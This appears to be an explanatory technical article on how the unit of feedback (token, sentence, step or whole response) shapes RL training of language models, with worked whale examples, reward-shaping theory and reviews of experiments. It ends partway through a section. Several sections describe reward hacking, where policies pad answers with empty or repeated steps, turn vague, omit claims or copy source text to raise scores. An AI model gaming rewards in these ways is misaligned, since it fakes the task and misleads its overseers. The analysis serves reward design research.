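# How the unit of feedback (token, clause, sentence, step or whole response) changes what a language model learns

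## What a unit of feedback is and where training uses one

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first train the model to predict the next token in a very large body of text, then train it further on feedback about the text it produces. A person, a program or another model judges that text, and an algorithm makes text judged good more likely and text judged bad less likely. Developers must also choose the unit of feedback, which is the stretch of text to which one judgement, reward or update weight applies.

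Five units recur in the research. Suppose a user asks whether a whale is a fish or a mammal, and the model answers:

> Whales breathe air. They lay eggs, and they nurse their young. A whale is a mammal.

Counting each word as one token and ignoring punctuation, the answer divides like this:

| Unit | Pieces | Where the cuts fall |
|---|---|---|
| Token | 16 | Whales / breathe / air / They / lay / eggs / and so on |
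| Clause | 4 | Whales breathe air / They lay eggs / and they nurse their young / A whale is a mammal |
| Sentence | 3 | At each full stop |
| Reasoning step | 2 | Evidence (two sentences) / conclusion (one sentence) |
| Response | 1 | No cuts |

Tokens and whole responses have clear boundaries. Any unit between them is a segment, a run of consecutive tokens treated as one unit, and needs a rule for where it starts and ends. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, used software to find sentences and then split those at commas and semicolons. Reasoning steps are less clearly defined. The two-step division above assumes that the model put its evidence on one line and its conclusion on the next; splitting at full stops would give three steps. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) treats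 the definition of a step as a design decision in its own right.

### How feedback changes the model

Reinforcement learning treats the language model as a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to every possible next token given the text so far. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reduces the main algorithms to one shape, the policy gradient:

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \sum_t A_t \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

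Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $\theta$ is the model's parameters. The gradient term is the direction of parameter change that makes that token more likely. The advantage $A_t$ measures how much better the result was than some baseline. A positive value makes the token more likely, and a negative value makes it less likely. The update therefore always applies to individual tokens, whatever unit the judge evaluated. Credit assignment is the rule that turns judgements into a number for each token.

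In standard reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the judgements are comparisons. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, labelers ranked between four and nine whole responses to each prompt. The researchers then fitted a reward model $r$, a network that scores text, on every pair of preferred response $y_w$ and dispreferred response $y_l$:

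$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ squeezes the difference in scores into a probability, and the loss falls as the preferred response pulls ahead. Once trained, the reward model gives one number, $R$, to each complete response. A policy that chases $R$ too hard drifts into text the reward model scores badly, in the sense of wrongly, so the recipe also charges the policy for moving away from its starting point $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. This KL penalty applies at every token. In the usual implementation the reward at position $t$ of a response of length $T$ is

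$$r_t = R\cdot \mathbf{1}[t=T] \;-\; \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x,y_{<t})}$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Even the plainest recipe therefore mixes two units, since the preference covers a response and the penalty covers a token.

The algorithm that usually consumes these rewards is proximal policy optimization (PPO). It trains a value model, which predicts at each token how much reward is still to come, and it computes the advantage from the gap between prediction and result. Advantages can then differ from token to token although the reward model gave only one score. PPO also reuses each batch of text for several updates, and corrects for that with the importance ratio $\rho_t$, the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. It maximises

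$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big)$$

which stops pushing a token once its probability has already moved far enough in the desired direction. Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, count four networks in this set-up: policy, reference model, reward model and value model.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which drops the value model. The policy writes a group of responses to the same prompt (64 in the paper's experiments), and the group itself supplies the baseline:

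$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Every token in response $i$ gets the same $A_i$. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, calls this a crude approximation that works for shorter texts. But responses are often long. According to Zhang, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 averages about 23,000 tokens per response on a competition mathematics test, and all the tokens in a response would share one value.

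Outcome supervision gives feedback only on the final answer or the whole response. Process supervision gives feedback on each reasoning step, often from a process reward model trained to score steps. *DeepSeekMath* tried both. For process supervision, it normalised the step scores across a group of responses to the same question, then gave each token the sum of the normalised scores for its own step and all later steps.

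A different route does without reinforcement learning. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) (DPO) trains the policy on the preference pairs themselves. It scores a response by how much more likely the policy makes it than the starting model did, $s(y) = \beta \log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,/\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$, and puts that score where the reward model's stood in the earlier loss:

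$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(s(y_w) - s(y_l)\big)$$

The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. One label on a pair of responses therefore pushes up the log-probability of every token in the preferred response with equal weight, and pushes down that of every token in the other.

### Four places where a unit enters

People who describe a method as "token-level" or "sentence-level" may have any of four separate choices in mind.

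One place where training uses a unit of feedback is in the judge's labels. The unit a judge labels can differ from the text it reads. For example, the reward models that Wu and colleagues trained read the question and the whole answer but scored one segment at a time. Their annotators marked irrelevance and repetition by sub-sentence, factual errors by sentence, and missing information by whole response. Annotators seldom agreed on exactly where an error began and ended, but they agreed reasonably well on whether a sentence contained one, and the researchers set the units accordingly. Missing information has no location in the text, so a label on the whole response suits it best. Fine labels need not come from people. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes methods in which a stronger model edits or critiques the response and the changes become token labels, and others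 that train a token-level reward model from outcome labels alone.

Training methods also differ in where they place the reward. Standard RLHF puts it on the last token of the response, while Wu and colleagues put each segment's reward on that segment's last token. Nearly all language-model training leaves future rewards undiscounted, as Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, so a reward at the end reaches every earlier token at full strength. A reward placed in the middle reaches only the text before it, so later text gets no credit or blame from that reward.

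Methods also differ in which tokens share an advantage. Outcome-supervised GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, while PPO estimates one for each token. Some methods combine a response-level advantage with a finer-grained one. *Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) uses a weighted sum of response-level and token-level advantages. *GRPO-VPS* (2026) takes the response's advantage and adds 1.2 times the increase, over the current segment, in the probability the model assigns to the correct answer.

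Finally, the algorithm normalises or clips the update over some unit of text. GRPO averages over the tokens in each response and then over the responses in the group. DAPO, the variant used in *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), instead divides by the total number of tokens in the group. PPO and GRPO clip the importance ratio for each token, while Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), as Lambert describes it, clips a single ratio for the whole response.

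| Method | What the judge labels | Where the reward sits | Tokens sharing an advantage | Ratio clipped per |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF with PPO | Response | Last token | None | Token |
| GRPO, outcome supervision | Response | End of response | Whole response | Token |
| GRPO, process supervision | Step | End of each step | One step | Token |
| GSPO | Response | End of response | Whole response | Response |
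| Fine-Grained RLHF (Wu and colleagues) | Sub-sentence, sentence and response | Last token of each | None | Token |
| DPO | Pair of responses | No explicit reward | Whole response | No clipping |

A single method can use different units at different stages. *S2T-RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) starts with an ordinary reward model that scores the whole response. It swaps each sentence for alternatives, measures how much the score changes, and uses the result to divide the response's reward among its sentences. A small network then divides each sentence's share among its tokens, and these shares scale the token advantages in PPO. The label therefore covers the whole response, the reward is first divided by sentence, and the update works by token. Chen, Zhu and colleagues include the sentence stage because a noisy preference about a whole response contains no judgement of single tokens,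 so dividing it directly among them can amplify the noise. Their argument is useful because it distinguishes dividing one score into sixteen parts from collecting sixteen judgements.

### Scoring the whale answer three ways

The whale answer's only false claim, that whales lay eggs, is in its middle sentence. Suppose the model sampled one other answer in the same group, also sixteen words in three sentences, but entirely true. GRPO's normalisation then gives exact numbers (using the standard deviation calculated by dividing by the number of scores).

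In the first case, a judge reads the whole response and fails it if it contains a falsehood. The two answers score 0 and 1, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the whale answer's advantage is −1 on all sixteen words. "Whales breathe air" gets the same penalty as "lay eggs".

If the judge scores each sentence, the whale answer gets 1, 0, 1 and its rival gets 1, 1, 1. After normalisation, each true sentence scores +0.45 and the false one scores −2.24. If each token takes only its own sentence's score, training penalises just one piece of true text, "and they nurse their young", because it is in the same sentence as the false claim about eggs. Under the *DeepSeekMath* rule, which adds the scores of later steps, the opening sentence gets 0.45 − 2.24 + 0.45 = −1.34, so the update makes it less likely even though the judge marked it true.

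With token labels, the judge marks "lay" and "eggs" as wrong and passes the other thirty words in the group. Those two words get −3.87 each, and the rest get +0.26 each.

| Text | Whole response | Sentence, own score | Sentence, own and later scores | Token, own score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whales breathe air | −1.00 | +0.45 | −1.34 | +0.26 |
| They | −1.00 | −2.24 | −1.79 | +0.26 |
| lay eggs | −1.00 | −2.24 | −1.79 | −3.87 |
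| and they nurse their young | −1.00 | −2.24 | −1.79 | +0.26 |
| A whale is a mammal | −1.00 | +0.45 | +0.45 | +0.26 |

Only the last column leaves all the true text unpenalized, because the labels are perfect and each token gets only its own score. If each token's score also included the scores of later tokens, "Whales" would get −4.13.

Some of this punishment is fairer than it looks, because an opening can lead a model into an error, and a rule that never penalized earlier words for later errors could not teach the model to avoid such openings. The penalty can also cancel out. If the other answer also begins with "Whales breathe air", the later-scores rule gives those words +1.34 there, which exactly offsets the −1.34. The harm remains when true text appears mostly in bad answers. PPO offers another remedy, since an accurate value model would predict less reward only once "lay eggs" appeared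 and so would concentrate the penalty there, though Zhang notes that the quality of such token-level baselines is still disputed.

Outcome supervision can also err in the opposite direction, by rewarding a mistake. A checker that reads only the conclusion passes the whale answer, because a whale is a mammal. If the other answer had concluded "fish", all sixteen words of the whale answer would get +1, including the error about eggs.

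### What to ask of the experiments, and what they must hold fixed

The arithmetic shows which parts of a response the feedback acts on, but not what a model learns after many thousands of updates. Three questions about behaviour matter most. Does the unit change how much filler the model writes, meaning text or steps that add length but no information or progress? Does it teach the model to hedge ("whales may lay eggs") or to leave claims out, and does the model hedge more on claims that are less likely to be true? Do the remaining errors come early or late, and in the reasoning or the conclusion? Yang and colleagues give a reason to look beyond accuracy. Sparse rewards give a policy fewer opportunities for reward hacking, which is raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure, while dense rewards can teach it to imitate the surface of careful reasoning.

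An ablation, an experiment that changes one component and keeps the rest, can answer these questions only if nothing but the unit changes. Often the labels improve at the same time. Wu and colleagues collected whole-answer preferences and marked error spans from the same workers, and each task took about six minutes per question. Annotation time was therefore similar, but a marked span also tells the reward model what kind of error occurred and where. Reward values can change too. In the whale example, the penalty on "lay eggs" grew from −1 to −3.87 only because zeros became rarer. A reader who saw only the trained models might attribute the effect of the larger penalty to the finer unit. Normalisation, clipping, the rule for combining segment scores and the budget must also stay the same. Chen and colleagues keep their reward model fixed, but they query it again for every altered sentence.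 Zhang's survey audits papers for such problems, including whether they name a proper comparator and match budgets.

*Token-Level Credit Assignment Optimization for Generative Document Retrieval* (2026) comes closer than most studies to isolating the effect of the unit of feedback. It trains models to find a document by generating its identifier token by token, and compares a sequence-level reward with a token-level one, using GRPO for both. With the token-level reward, the share of queries with the right document in first place rose from 39.10% to 39.60% on one dataset and from 48.80% to 50.02% on another. These gains are small, and the change of unit may not account for all of them, because the token-level reward checks each position against the correct identifier and so provides information that a single score at the end does not.

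## When the unit changes the goal and when it changes only the speed of learning

Dividing feedback into smaller units can change which response scores highest, or it can leave the ranking of complete responses unchanged and only help the model find the good ones sooner. Which effect it has depends more on the aggregation rule, or how segment scores combine into one value, than on the length of the segments.

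### Rewarding the change from one prefix to the next

Suppose a response has $L$ segments, and a scorer can rate any unfinished version of it. Let $\Phi_k$ be the score of the prompt followed by the first $k$ segments, so that $\Phi_0$ covers the prompt alone and $\Phi_L$ covers the complete response. Each segment earns the change it causes:

$$r_k = \Phi_k - \Phi_{k-1}$$

Without discounting, each intermediate score enters the total once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and drops out:

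$$\sum_{k=1}^{L} r_k = \Phi_L - \Phi_0$$

All responses to one prompt share the same $\Phi_0$, so the total ranks them exactly as the whole-response score does, whether the segments are tokens, sentences or paragraphs. Wu and colleagues used this rule in their detoxification experiment, where the reward for each sentence was the drop in toxicity score it caused.

For the whale answer, suppose the scorer gives 0.5 before the answer starts, 0.6 after "Whales breathe air", 0.1 after the sentence about eggs and 0.2 at the end. The three sentences get +0.1, −0.5 and +0.1, which add up to −0.3, the same as 0.2 − 0.5.

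The average update stays the same too. A token in segment $k$ gets credit for its own segment's reward and all later ones, which add up to $\Phi_L - \Phi_{k-1}$. This differs from a single reward at the end only by the subtracted $\Phi_{k-1}$, which is fixed before the model writes the token. The subtraction cancels out over many samples because the gradient terms for all possible next tokens, weighted by their probabilities, sum to zero. The variance does change. The whale sentences now get −0.3, −0.4 and +0.1, whereas a single reward with a baseline of 0.5 would give all three −0.3. "A whale is a mammal" is no longer penalized for the claim about eggs. A good scorer reduces the variance in this way, but an erratic one can increase it.

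This argument fails if each segment gets only its own reward, because a segment that causes a small loss then gets no credit for a larger gain it makes possible later. The exception is when the scorer accurately predicts the final score, because the change $r_k$ then already estimates the segment's advantage.

It also fails if the reward is the score itself instead of the change in score. Developers often score a half-finished solution by letting a model complete it many times and counting the correct answers. If the chance of success stays at 0.8 throughout, a three-step solution gets a total reward of 2.4 and a ten-step solution gets 8, although the extra steps achieved nothing. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, proved that the problem can occur even when the number of steps is fixed. In the case they constructed, the policy that maximises the summed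 scores (Q-values) falls short of the best policy by at least a third of the maximum reward. Summed advantages, which subtract the score before each step from the score after it, preserve the best policy.

### Potential-based reward shaping

The general result is much older than language models. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, considered an agent that moves between states and collects rewards, and asked what a designer can add to those rewards without changing the best behaviour. Their answer was the difference in a "potential" function $\Phi$ of the state:

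$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which is usually 1 for text, and the state is the prompt plus everything written so far. They also showed that any other kind of added reward can make a worse policy optimal, unless the designer knows more about the problem.

Klassen (2016), in slides also titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrates the danger with a bicycle. Each move has a reward of −1, and reaching the goal has a reward of 100. To speed up learning, a designer adds 3 for each move towards the goal. One move forward and one back now total 2 − 1 = +1, so the bicycle does best by going back and forth forever. If the designer instead uses a potential that rises by 3 with each position closer to the goal, the backward move also loses 3, and the round trip again totals −2. Klassen quotes a 1998 study that ran into the same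 problem when a simulated cyclist, rewarded for riding towards the goal but not penalised for riding away, circled its starting point.

A model can collect a bonus repeatedly by adding sentences, even though text cannot return to an earlier state because every new token makes a new prefix. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that repeated per-step bonuses can favour longer trajectories or a delayed ending. In mathematical reasoning, *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) found that process rewards led models to repeat unnecessary steps. One of its remedies uses the difference between the rewards of adjacent steps, which limits the total reward.

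The guarantee holds even if the potential is wrong or changes during training, as *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) explains. *HarnessMDP* (2026) gives a version that suits neural networks well, in which shaping shifts every policy's expected total reward by the same constant. Shaping therefore preserves the ranking of the policies a network can represent, which helps when the network cannot represent the best policy.

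A bad potential can still waste a lot of training by steering exploration towards poor text. Klassen notes that the ideal potential is the optimal value function, which gives the reward that the best policy would expect from each state onwards. The potential then drops as soon as the model makes a mistake. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) describes this pattern in formal proofs, where the change is positive along valid steps, negative at the first error and zero afterwards. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that for several algorithms shaping produces the same updates as starting with different value estimates, so the potential works like an initial guess about which states are promising.

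Practical training can break the guarantee. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) lists two conditions for it: the discount in the shaping term must match the discount on the rewards, and the potential must be zero once the episode ends. The prefix-difference rule meets the second condition because the whole-response score serves as the real reward at the end. Suppose instead that a developer gives a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and adds the changes in a separate process score. If the process score does not return to zero at the end, the total is the correctness reward plus $\Phi_L - \Phi_0$, and a wrong answer with a high process score could receive a higher total than a correct one. In *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026), the intermediate scores also cancel, so the sentence-level changes add up to one bonus for the finished response and training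 never has to score the sentences in between. Because that bonus remains in the total, two responses that a correctness checker scores the same can receive different rewards.

Normalisation is a less obvious problem. If an algorithm subtracts an average reward $\mu$ from every segment, a response with $L$ segments loses $L\mu$ in total. With $\mu = -0.1$, a ten-sentence answer gains 1.0 and a three-sentence answer gains only 0.3, so the subtraction favours longer answers. *TACO* (2026), which trains models to use tools with a reward of the prefix-difference form, acknowledges that it can't fully guarantee that the goal is unchanged, because it uses GRPO's normalisation and an approximate potential.

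### What sums, averages and minimums reward

Many methods judge each segment separately and then combine the scores. For example, a response might have four sentences, each independently 90% likely to be true, and a judge that gives +1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one. Each sentence then scores 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 on average. The model could add a fifth sentence that is certain but empty, such as "Many people find whales interesting", which scores 1, or an informative one that is only 60% likely to be true, which scores 0.2 on average.

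| Expected total under each rule | Four sentences | With the empty sentence | With the 60% sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 3.20 | 4.20 | 3.40 |
| Average | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| Chance that all are true | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.39 |
| Minimum | 0.31 | 0.31 | −0.21 |
| Prefix differences, where the score is 1 until the first falsehood and 0 after it | −0.34 | −0.34 | −0.61 |
| Prefix differences, where the score is informative truths minus falsehoods | 3.20 | 3.20 | 3.40 |

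Padding raises the reward most under the sum, which adds a full point for every empty sentence. It also raises the average, though by less with each added sentence; sixteen empty sentences raise it from 0.80 to 0.96. Padding doesn't change the reward under the minimum or the all-true rule. In practice, such incentives can make responses worse. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) found that with two ordinary kinds of process reward, the measured reward rose quickly while the text became repetitive and accuracy fell. A reward that tied each step to the final outcome avoided this.

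The three scoring rules reward leaving sentences out under different conditions. The sum rewards including any sentence that is more likely true than false. The average rewards dropping any sentence that is less reliable than the others are on average, so cutting the 60% sentence raises the expected score from 0.68 to 0.80. The all-true rule rewards dropping any sentence that might be false. With the 60% sentence already gone, dropping one of the 90% sentences raises the chance of a flawless answer from 0.66 to 0.73, and an empty response gets a perfect score.

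The minimum also stops penalizing false sentences after the first, which already brings the score to −1, whereas every false sentence lowers the sum. Even so, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) lists minimum-based credit, as in the method PURE, among the ways to suppress reward hacking.

Every rule that scores only truth rewards vagueness. Suppose the model takes the sentence that is 60% likely to be true and makes it vague enough to be 95% likely. The summed score rises from 3.40 to 4.10, the average score from 0.68 to 0.82 and the chance that everything is true from 0.39 to 0.62. Only a score that also penalizes the lost information can discourage this.

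Prefix differences create the same incentives here as the whole-response score, as the last two rows of the table show. If that score penalizes any falsehood and ignores information, the model should still say as little as possible. The sum would stop rewarding padding, and would match the last row exactly, if the judge gave empty sentences 0 instead of +1.

Reward values can shift the threshold for omitting a sentence in the same way. If a true sentence adds 1 to the reward and a false one subtracts $c$, adding a sentence raises the expected sum only when its chance of being true exceeds $c/(1+c)$. This threshold is 50% when $c = 1$ and 90% when $c = 9$. The same threshold applies when single claims are rewarded for factuality and the rewards are summed. A larger penalty can therefore make a model more cautious even if the unit of feedback stays the same.

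### Coarse credit blames innocent text, and fine credit is noisy

Two methods with the same goal can differ in how well they estimate which parts of a response deserve credit. A step-level advantage avoids the penalty that true sentences received in the whale answer, but each comparison uses fewer samples.

*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses this trade-off for agents, models that act over many steps in an environment. Coarse credit $E$ comes from comparing whole attempts at a task. Fine credit $S$ comes from comparing what happened after steps at which the agent saw the same thing. Both try to estimate the true advantage of an action. Let $M_E$ and $M_S$ be their mean squared errors, and let $\chi$ measure how far the two errors move together. A mixture $(1-\lambda)E + \lambda S$ then has the error

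$$(1-\lambda)^2 M_E + \lambda^2 M_S + 2\lambda(1-\lambda)\chi$$

and the best weight on fine credit, limited to the range from 0 to 1, is

$$\lambda^\star = \frac{M_E - \chi}{M_E + M_S - 2\chi}$$

The paper then models the coarse estimate as losing a fraction $\eta$ of the true difference between actions, while the fine estimate keeps all of it. If the value of the available actions varies by $C$ (in normalised units), the coarse error is $\eta^2 C$ plus noise. Suppose coarse credit loses 80% of the difference and has a noise variance of 0.1, fine credit has a noise variance of 0.5, and the two noises are independent. A consequential choice might have $C = 2$ and a minor one $C = 0.1$:

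| | Consequential choice | Minor choice |
|---|---|---|
| Error of coarse credit | 1.38 | 0.16 |
| Error of fine credit | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Best weight on fine credit | 0.73 | 0.25 |
| Error of the best mixture | 0.37 | 0.12 |

Assigning credit to smaller units adds noise, which is worth accepting where the model's choice affects the result. When the alternatives would all have led to much the same result, the finer credit adds little else, so no single unit suits every part of a response.

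A training algorithm cannot observe $C$, so the method uses surprise as a stand-in: the less probable the model's output at a step, relative to the rest of the attempt, the more weight fine credit gets. The researchers tested this on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, with a model of 1.5 billion parameters, and kept the two advantage estimates and their normalisation fixed:

| Credit used | Tasks completed |
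|---|---|
| Whole attempt only | 85.94% |
| Step only | 84.60% |
| Best fixed mixture (half each) | 93.05% |
| Mixture adapted to each step | 96.88% |
| Same weights, shuffled among steps | 88.54% |

The shuffled run is the most informative control because it keeps the same weights and changes only where they are applied. The differences still call for some caution because the researchers evaluated one selected checkpoint with three random seeds, which does not measure how much results vary between training runs. The 1.34-point gap between the two pure units may be due to chance, but the gain from combining them is much larger. The steps here are whole actions in an environment, so the best weights for sentences could be quite different.

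### When outcome labels are almost as good as step labels

Step labels are expensive, and coarse labels can sometimes be turned into fine ones. Jia and colleagues asked how much data this requires. In their setting each attempt has $H$ steps with hidden rewards, and the label $R$ reveals only the total. They fit a step-reward model $\hat r$ whose predictions add up to the observed totals:

$$\hat r = \arg\min_{r} \sum_{(\tau,R)} \Big(\sum_{h=1}^{H} r(s_h,a_h) - R\Big)^2$$

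The fitted rewards then fill in the missing step labels, and any algorithm that needs step labels can use them. For any policy $\pi$, the error in its estimated value is, with high probability, at most of the order

$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{sa}}\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of labelled attempts, $|\mathcal R|$ is the number of candidate reward models and $\delta$ is the allowed chance of failure. The coverage term $C_{\text{sa}}$ is the largest ratio between how often $\pi$ reaches a state and takes an action there and how often the policy that produced the data did. The cost of coarse labels grows only polynomially with the number of steps, not exponentially.

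This is surprising, since a model could fit every total while making large errors on individual steps that cancel out. These errors usually can't do harm because different attempts pass through the same states. Suppose two openings lead to the same state, from which two endings are possible, and the fitted rewards match all four totals. The error on each opening must then cancel the error on each ending, so any new mixture of these openings and endings also gets the correct total. The policies' values are therefore right, even though the individual step rewards may still be wrong.

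The theorem assumes that the label is, on average, the sum of the step rewards, that the data are fixed in advance, that the true reward is among the candidates and that the data cover what the new policy will do. Ren and Xie (2026) showed in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* that even under these assumptions, outcome labels require more data than step labels by a factor of $H$, and no algorithm can avoid this. If an attempt counts as a success only when every step succeeds, as in a proof, the number of attempts required can grow as $2^H$, because a failure label does not show which step failed. With twenty two-way choices, random attempts would succeed about once in a million.

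Most reinforcement learning for language models also generates new text during training, which the theorem does not cover. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) gives an efficient algorithm for that case under a related coverage condition. It also includes a two-step problem in which outcome feedback needs exponentially more samples than step feedback as the number of reward parameters grows.

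The coverage assumption is the hardest to meet for text. When the state is the full prefix, two different openings never lead to the same state, so the cancellation argument, which needs paths that cross, doesn't apply. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that coverage then has to hold for entire responses. If a new policy is twice as likely as the old one to make each of twenty choices, the ratio of their probabilities that matters for coverage is 2 in an environment where paths merge at every step, but $2^{20}$, or about a million, for complete token sequences. The result therefore gives developers little reason to assume that whole-response labels can replace step labels without much more data, unless different wordings can share a state, for example because they reach the same intermediate result.

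## Rewards for phrases, sentences and whole answers in RLHF

Rewards for pieces of an open-ended answer come either from people who judge each piece or from an algorithm that takes the usual preference between two whole responses and divides it among their pieces. Human labels on small pieces contain information that a whole-response preference lacks, so a better result may come mostly from that information rather than from the smaller unit. Dividing a preference adds no new judgement, so it tests the effect of the unit more fairly, though it requires new choices about scale and normalisation.

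### Human labels for each kind of error

Fine-Grained RLHF, the method of Wu and colleagues, trains a separate reward model for each kind of error that its annotators marked: relevance by sub-sentence, factuality by sentence and completeness by whole response. The reward at token $t$ adds up whatever judgements fall due there:

$$r_t = \sum_{k=1}^{3}\sum_{j=1}^{L_k} \mathbf{1}[t=T_j^k]\; w_k R_k(x,y,j) \;-\; \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x,y_{<t})}$$

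Here $k$ is the kind of error, $L_k$ is the number of segments that reward model $R_k$ scores, and $T_j^k$ is the position of the last token in segment $j$. The relevance and factuality models give each segment +1 or −1, while the completeness score can take any value. In the main experiment the weights $w_k$ were 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for factuality and 0.3 for completeness.

If every sub-sentence in the whale answer counts as relevant, and we ignore the KL penalty, "air" gets 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8. "Eggs" gets only 0.3, because the comma after it ends a sub-sentence but not a sentence. The penalty for the false claim comes five words later, at "young", which gets 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2. The last word gets 0.8 plus 0.3 times the completeness score.

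When two workers labelled the same 300 answers, they agreed about relevance on 83% of sub-sentences, about factual errors on 92% of sentences and about completeness on 85% of responses. They rarely agreed on the exact spans.

The models answered ambiguous questions from Wikipedia passages in about a hundred tokens. The policy was T5-large, a small model by later standards, and the baseline was ordinary RLHF on preferences from the same workers. On 200 test questions, annotators judged the fine-grained model's answer more complete in 19.5% of cases, less complete in 9.5%, and tied in the rest. The fine-grained model also made fewer factual errors and wrote less irrelevant text. Overall quality was closer, with 30.5% wins and 24.5% losses, or about 61 answers against 49, a difference that chance could easily produce.

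Removing one reward model at a time had much larger effects. The first two columns of scores give the share of segments that the relevance and factuality models passed:

| Reward models in training | Relevant | Factual | Completeness score | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before RLHF) | 51.4% | 73.5% | 0.065 | 96.7 |
| All three | 51.6% | 82.5% | 0.266 | 101.8 |
| Without relevance | 24.9% | 77.1% | 0.742 | 179.3 |
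| Without factuality | 71.6% | 64.0% | −0.177 | 78.1 |
| Without completeness | 56.5% | 79.9% | 0.123 | 93.9 |

Without the relevance model, the policy copied long stretches of the passages, and its answers came close to the 200-token limit. When asked what it cost to raise the cruise ship Costa Concordia, it described the whole salvage operation and gave the total cost twice. Without the factuality model, its answers were direct but didn't draw on the passages and contained made-up facts.

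The weights help explain the copying. Factuality rewards add up over sentences, so each true sentence copied from a passage adds 0.5 whether or not it answers the question. With the relevance model in place, a true but irrelevant sentence with one sub-sentence still gains 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. If a comma splits it into two sub-sentences, it receives 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1. Because the two rewards use units of different sizes, the reward for filler depends on punctuation. The completeness score also rewards copying, and the ablation can't separate the two incentives.

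The experiment used only one unit for each kind of error, so it doesn't show how much the unit contributed and how much the kind of error did. Nobody trained a policy on factuality labels for whole responses, or on completeness labels for sentences. Wu and colleagues could have tested the unit by adding up each reward model's scores and placing the total on the last token. The labels also differed in quality. The preference reward model picked the better answer in only 57.2% of pairs, where guessing gives 50%. The completeness model reached 70.9%, although it also compares whole responses. Asking a narrower question, and using a rule to build the pairs from corrected answers, made the label easier to learn without changing the unit.

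Reward values alone could reverse the result too. Keeping all units fixed, Wu and colleagues changed only the relevance weight:

| Relevance weight | Factual | Completeness score | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 76.0% | −0.231 | 74.9 |
| 0.3 | 81.6% | 0.139 | 98.7 |
| 0.2 | 86.0% | 0.241 | 109.6 |

On the same test set, preference RLHF scored 78.1% for factuality and 0.101 for completeness. The fine-grained model scored higher with a relevance weight of 0.3, but lower on both measures with a weight of 0.4.

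Their detoxification experiment comes much closer to isolating the effect of the feedback unit. GPT-2 continued prompts that tend to provoke toxic text, writing up to 48 tokens, and Perspective, an existing toxicity classifier, supplied the reward. One policy got a single reward for the complete text, while the other got a reward after each sentence for how much that sentence reduced toxicity. Both reward schemes rank complete texts in the same order.

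| | Toxicity (worst of four samples, averaged over prompts) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 before training | 0.192 | 9.58 |
| One reward per text | 0.130 | 11.75 |
| One reward per sentence | 0.081 | 9.77 |

Perplexity measures how improbable the text is under a larger model, so a lower value suggests more fluent writing. Toxicity also fell faster during training with sentence rewards, as expected if rewarding smaller units speeds up learning without changing the goal.

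However, Wu and colleagues trained the two policies with different settings. After searching the same range for both, they used a KL weight of 0.3 for the single reward and 0.1 for the sentence rewards. A weaker penalty lets toxicity fall further, but in their search it also raised perplexity, so it can't easily explain an improvement in both. They also used different values of $\lambda$, a PPO setting that controls how strongly later prediction errors affect the advantage of earlier tokens. An error 47 tokens ahead has 62% of the weight of an immediate one at 0.99, the single-reward setting, but only 9% at 0.95, the sentence-reward setting. A reward at the end of a long text needs the higher value to affect the opening words, whereas sentence rewards work with the lower value, which is less noisy. A finer unit may help partly because it permits this lower value.

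### One preference label, divided at uncertain words

Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, used only preferences between whole responses. Their method first cuts each response into short segments. A new segment starts wherever the model, before RLHF, was unsure which token would come next:

$$H\big(\pi_{\text{SFT}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<i})\big) > c$$

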